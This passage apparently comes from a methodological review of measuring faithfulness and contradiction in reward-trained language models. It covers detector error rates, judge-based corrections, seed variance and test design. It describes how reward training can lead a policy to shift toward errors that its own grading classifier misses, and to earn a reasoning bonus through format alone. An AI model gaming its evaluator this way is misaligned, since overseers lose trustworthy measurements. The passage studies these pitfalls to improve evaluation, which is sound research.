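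Testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of responses won't reveal this kind of shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can get the same scores on such a set whether it works, shifts the pressure to another bias or removes something useful. This is true even if the tester knows the true quality of every response, because the outcome depends on what the policy writes after training. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward, then measuring both the quality of the resulting responses and the traits that the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all of this evidence. For a contradiction penalty, the traits to watch would include relevance, length and how specific the claims are. Such a test can still miss a shift to a trait that nobody measured.

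## How reliably reductions in inconsistency are measured

Researchers usually measure a fall in contradictions by running a classifier or judge over a model's responses before and after training. The number of flagged responses can fall because the model contradicts its prompts less often, or because it now does so in ways the classifier or judge misses. Reward training can cause either change, and the count alone doesn't show which one happened.

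### An improvement that did not happen

Suppose a detector catches a share s of contradictory texts and wrongly flags a share f of sound ones. If the true rate of contradiction is t, then

reported rate = t · s + (1 − t) · f

If 20% of texts are contradictory, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of sound texts will report a rate of 24%, with 16 points from real contradictions and 8 from false alarms. If training leaves the true rate at 20% but replaces blatant contradictions with subtler ones, of which the detector catches only 40%, the reported rate falls to 16%, and contradictions seem to have dropped by a third. Halving the true rate to 10% without changing the kinds of error would look like a smaller improvement, because the reported rate would be 17%.

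*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a standard correction, which solves the formula for the true rate:

t = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

For the untrained model, this gives (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 20%, which is correct. But if the researchers apply the same s and f to the trained model, they get 8.6%, which increases the false drop from a third to more than half. They get the right answer only if they remeasure what share of the trained model's errors the detector catches.

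*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens with real judges. In one case, a Mistral model judged two other models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading the first model's answers and dividing by a small s − f magnifies any mismatch. This case compares two different models on correctness, but a policy also has different errors before and after reward training.

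No correction works if the judge misses too many defects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge evaluating AI agents that handle transactions caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one batch, it reported no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23.

### Grading with the reward's own classifier

The most common cause of such a shift is using the same classifier to supply the reward and to measure the result. Training makes the responses that the classifier accepts more likely, including those it accepts wrongly. The remaining errors are then mostly ones the classifier can't detect, so it counts few of them.

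Yu and colleagues warn that HARPO has this kind of "shared evaluator", and their figures suggest how much this could matter. The reward model measured an 85% fall in the share of summaries with unsupported text, from 7.34% to 1.08%, but it had caught only 60.8% of such summaries when tested against human labels. If it caught the same share here and raised no false alarms, the true rate before training was about 12.1%, including 4.7 percentage points that it missed. The reward did not penalize those. If they all remained after training, the true rate fell by roughly half, to about 5.8%.

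Roit and colleagues checked news summaries for unsupported content using both human raters and the classifier that supplied the reward. After training, the classifier flagged 85% fewer summaries as unsupported, while the raters flagged 40% fewer. Both rates fell by about 30 percentage points, so the improvement was real. But the raters still rejected more than two in five summaries, even though the classifier's results suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

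A second grader may not be independent of the first if the two are closely related. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on answers to questions about supplied documents, using both labels written by a language-model judge and human labels. One detector, the same kind of judge with a few examples added to its instructions, scored 93.0% against the judge's labels but 73.8% against the human ones. A detector fine-tuned from another model scored 68.5% and 72.7% respectively. Confirmation by a variant of the training judge is therefore weak evidence that inconsistency has fallen.

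### How accurate current detectors are

These tests often use two sets of human-labelled text. RAGTruth contains summaries, answers and descriptions of structured data by several models, and FaithBench contains summaries of articles chosen because detectors often disagreed about them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on both using balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful texts, so guessing scores 50%. The best judge given no examples scored 85.1% on RAGTruth summaries but only 68.8% on FaithBench. The larger version of AlignScore, the type of measure that Ye and colleagues used to test their summarisers, scored 67.9% on RAGTruth summaries and 62.8% on FaithBench when it checked claims one at a time, and barely above chance when it checked whole summaries.

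Showing a judge other summaries of the same article, with the errors marked by people, raised the best FaithBench score to 84.0%. This judge caught 81% of the unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 13% of the faithful ones, rates close to those of the detector in the worked example. The judge needs annotated summaries for every article, so it can't be used on new prompts without more human labelling.

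The next table shows how detectors' errors differ. The RAGTruth figures come from Yu and colleagues, and TRIVIA+ is the set of document questions that Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues built.

| Detector | Test set | Unfaithful texts caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | RAGTruth | 98.7% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | RAGTruth | 93.0% | 55.7% |
| HARPO's reward model | RAGTruth | 71.6% | 85.9% |
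| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | TRIVIA+ | 82.1% | 60.1% |
| o3-mini, shown annotated examples | FaithBench | 81.3% | 92.3% |

The values in the last column depend partly on the share of texts that were unfaithful, which was about two thirds in the FaithBench test and 35% in TRIVIA+. In the RAGTruth rows, the large general models miss few errors but raise many false alarms, while the trained reward model misses more errors and raises fewer false alarms. A detector that misses more errors is riskier to use as a reward, because the policy can shift toward errors the detector doesn't catch.

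Other methods score in a similar range. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports AUROC scores on RAGTruth of 0.79 with a general question and 0.88 with a question written for the task. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfaithful text as worse than a random faithful one. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026), detectors that use a model's internal activations reached 0.81 to 0.84, and using a model eighteen times larger gave almost no benefit.

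Much higher detection scores usually come from tests on artificial errors. A fine-tuned detector reached an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval, where researchers had instructed a model to write wrong answers. The same method scored 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, where the errors arose naturally. A reward-trained model's errors also arise naturally, so scores on artificial errors are a poor guide to how well a detector would measure the effects of reward training.

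### Agreement between people

People also disagree about faithfulness, which limits how accurate a detector can appear. On TRIVIA+, a single trained annotator was right about 77% of the time, barely better than the Claude judge's 74.9%. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Long documents are harder for both people and machines. The judge's F1 score fell from 0.71 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000.

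With shorter or better-defined material, people agree more, and automated judges usually lag behind them. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had two people and a GPT-5.1 judge score the faithfulness of 50 answers. The two people's scores correlated at 0.96, while the judge's correlation with each person was lower, though above 0.77. Valjakka and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their two annotators reached 0.81, and every automated method agreed with the human labels substantially less. However, that study tested judgments of factual correctness, not faithfulness to a document.

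The gap can be small when the task is narrow. In the *MedAgent-R1* experiments, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 whether a cited passage supported a single medical claim. Its kappa with physicians was 0.82, compared with 0.87 between physicians. Most disagreements involved claims that followed from the passage by one step of medical inference. The physicians accepted 82% of these and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. Many of the lower figures above come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so today's best models may do better on RAGTruth and FaithBench.

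Some apparent mistakes by judges are mistakes in the human labels. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older sets of labelled summaries and had two people review disagreements. When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on one set and 87% on the other. They upheld 43 of the 44 cases where both models flagged a summary that the original annotators had accepted. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors and could read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. Even so, some of the false alarms in the table are probably real errors that annotators overlooked.

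### Errors outside the detector's reach

A detector checks what a response states, so it can miss a response that misleads by what it leaves out. Suppose a leaflet says that a drug prevents migraines but is dangerous with blood thinners. A summary that says only that the drug prevents migraines would pass any entailment check, because the leaflet supports it, but it could harm a reader. Chen and colleagues say that their entailment-based measure may miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats. Rewards for faithfulness often encourage shorter text, so training could make these faults more common while the score improves.

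Judges are also weak at catching small additions to an otherwise accurate sentence. In an example from *Just Ask Jev*, a response added that an event had killed 224 people, and a judge missed that this figure was not in the source.

Published accuracy figures may also leave out the hardest cases. FaithBench's annotators labelled some summaries "benign", meaning that they add information that is true but absent from the article, and others "questionable". Tamber and colleagues excluded both groups from their accuracy scores, which removed 151 of the 750 summaries. Their best judge flagged 38 of the 67 questionable summaries. If training turns clear errors into questionable ones, the reported improvement will depend largely on how the grader treats questionable cases.

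### Differences between training runs

Reinforcement learning involves random sampling, so two runs with the same reward and data can produce different models. Researchers control the randomness with a number called a seed. If they train only once with each reward, they can't tell whether a difference between the models comes from the reward or the seed.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) measured this directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason in writing about whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, then decide. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other added a 30% bonus to a correct decision if cutting the reasoning short would have changed it, which was meant to make the decision depend on the reasoning. The study concerns faithfulness of reasoning rather than faithfulness to a prompt, but the statistical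 problem is the same for both.

One way to measure the result is to replace the reasoning with meaningless filler and calculate the share of decisions that change, then do the same while keeping the first half of the real reasoning. The difference between the two shares shows how much the content of the reasoning matters. In one study, this difference was 0.126 before training.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
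|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| With faithfulness bonus | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

The bonus would have seemed very helpful if only the second seed had been run, but harmful if only the third had. The averages with and without the bonus differ by 0.056, about one standard error, while the three runs with the simpler reward span 0.18. None of the six runs reached the untrained model's level. Mendi and Bent conclude that the bonus brought no measurable gain.

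Testing more conversations would not have solved the problem. Each of the six results, including the negative one, was statistically significant with conversations as the sample. That test shows that a particular trained model behaves in a certain way, but not that training with the same reward again would produce a similar model.

A policy could also earn the bonus by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever it contained. In the untrained model, filler changed 40% of decisions and cutting the reasoning in half changed 28%, so much of the effect came from disrupting the format.

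Seed variation matters most when the differences between methods are small. In HARPO's single runs, the plain average of rewards beat the gated reward on document questions by only three answers out of 2,556. The medical experiment averaged three seeds, and its drop in fabricated claims is far too large for ordinary variation to explain, but its half-point gain in accuracy is about as large as the spread between runs.

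Even when a comparison uses several seeds, the runs may differ in more than the reward. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the training algorithm, the data and the sampling settings also affect results. A fair comparison changes the reward and keeps these fixed.

### What a sound test requires

The *MedAgent-R1* evaluation comes closest to a sound test. It used a judge separate from the reward's classifier and added Gemini 3.1 Pro as a second judge. Graders from different model families are less likely to make the same mistakes as the reward classifier.

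Human checks are still necessary because independent judges can miss the same things. The sample should include responses from both the untrained and the trained model, since the judge's error rates may differ between them. With about 200 human-labelled responses from each model, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the inconsistency rate from 20% to 10%, but they would need about 1,450 from each to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 16%.

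A judge can make a smaller human sample go further. Fiedler had the most consistent results with a method called PPI++, which estimates each model's rate as

human rate on the sample + λ · (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate on the sample)

where λ is small if the judge is unreliable. Suppose people find contradictions in 20% of a sample in which the judge flags 15%, and the judge flags 16% of all responses. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 20.5%. The judge's tendency to miss errors cancels out because it affects both of its rates. In the biology case this method correctly put the first model ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8, so it can't fully rescue a very poor judge.

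A test also has to measure how much the responses say. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a faithfulness score that penalizes contradictions with the supplied documents. Systems with documents scored about 0.90, but the score rose to 0.978 with no documents because there was nothing to contradict. In the medical experiment, physicians listed the claims that a good summary of the evidence should contain, and the researchers scored each model's overlap with the list. The score was 65.1 before reinforcement learning, 58.7 after outcome-only training and 82.6 with the full reward, so the model trained with the full reward hadn't reduced its fabrications by saying less.

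The weakest part of that evaluation is its choice of prompts. Of the 800 questions used to measure fabrication, 600 came from the same three collections as the training questions, though the questions were different. HARPO's evaluation was better in this respect because it used news articles and questions from collections that weren't used in training. New prompts can also change how well the judge works. In Fiedler's tests, the Mistral judge's value of s − f for the same model was 0.40 on mathematics and 0.09 on biology. Researchers who test on new kinds of prompt therefore need human labels for those prompts as well.
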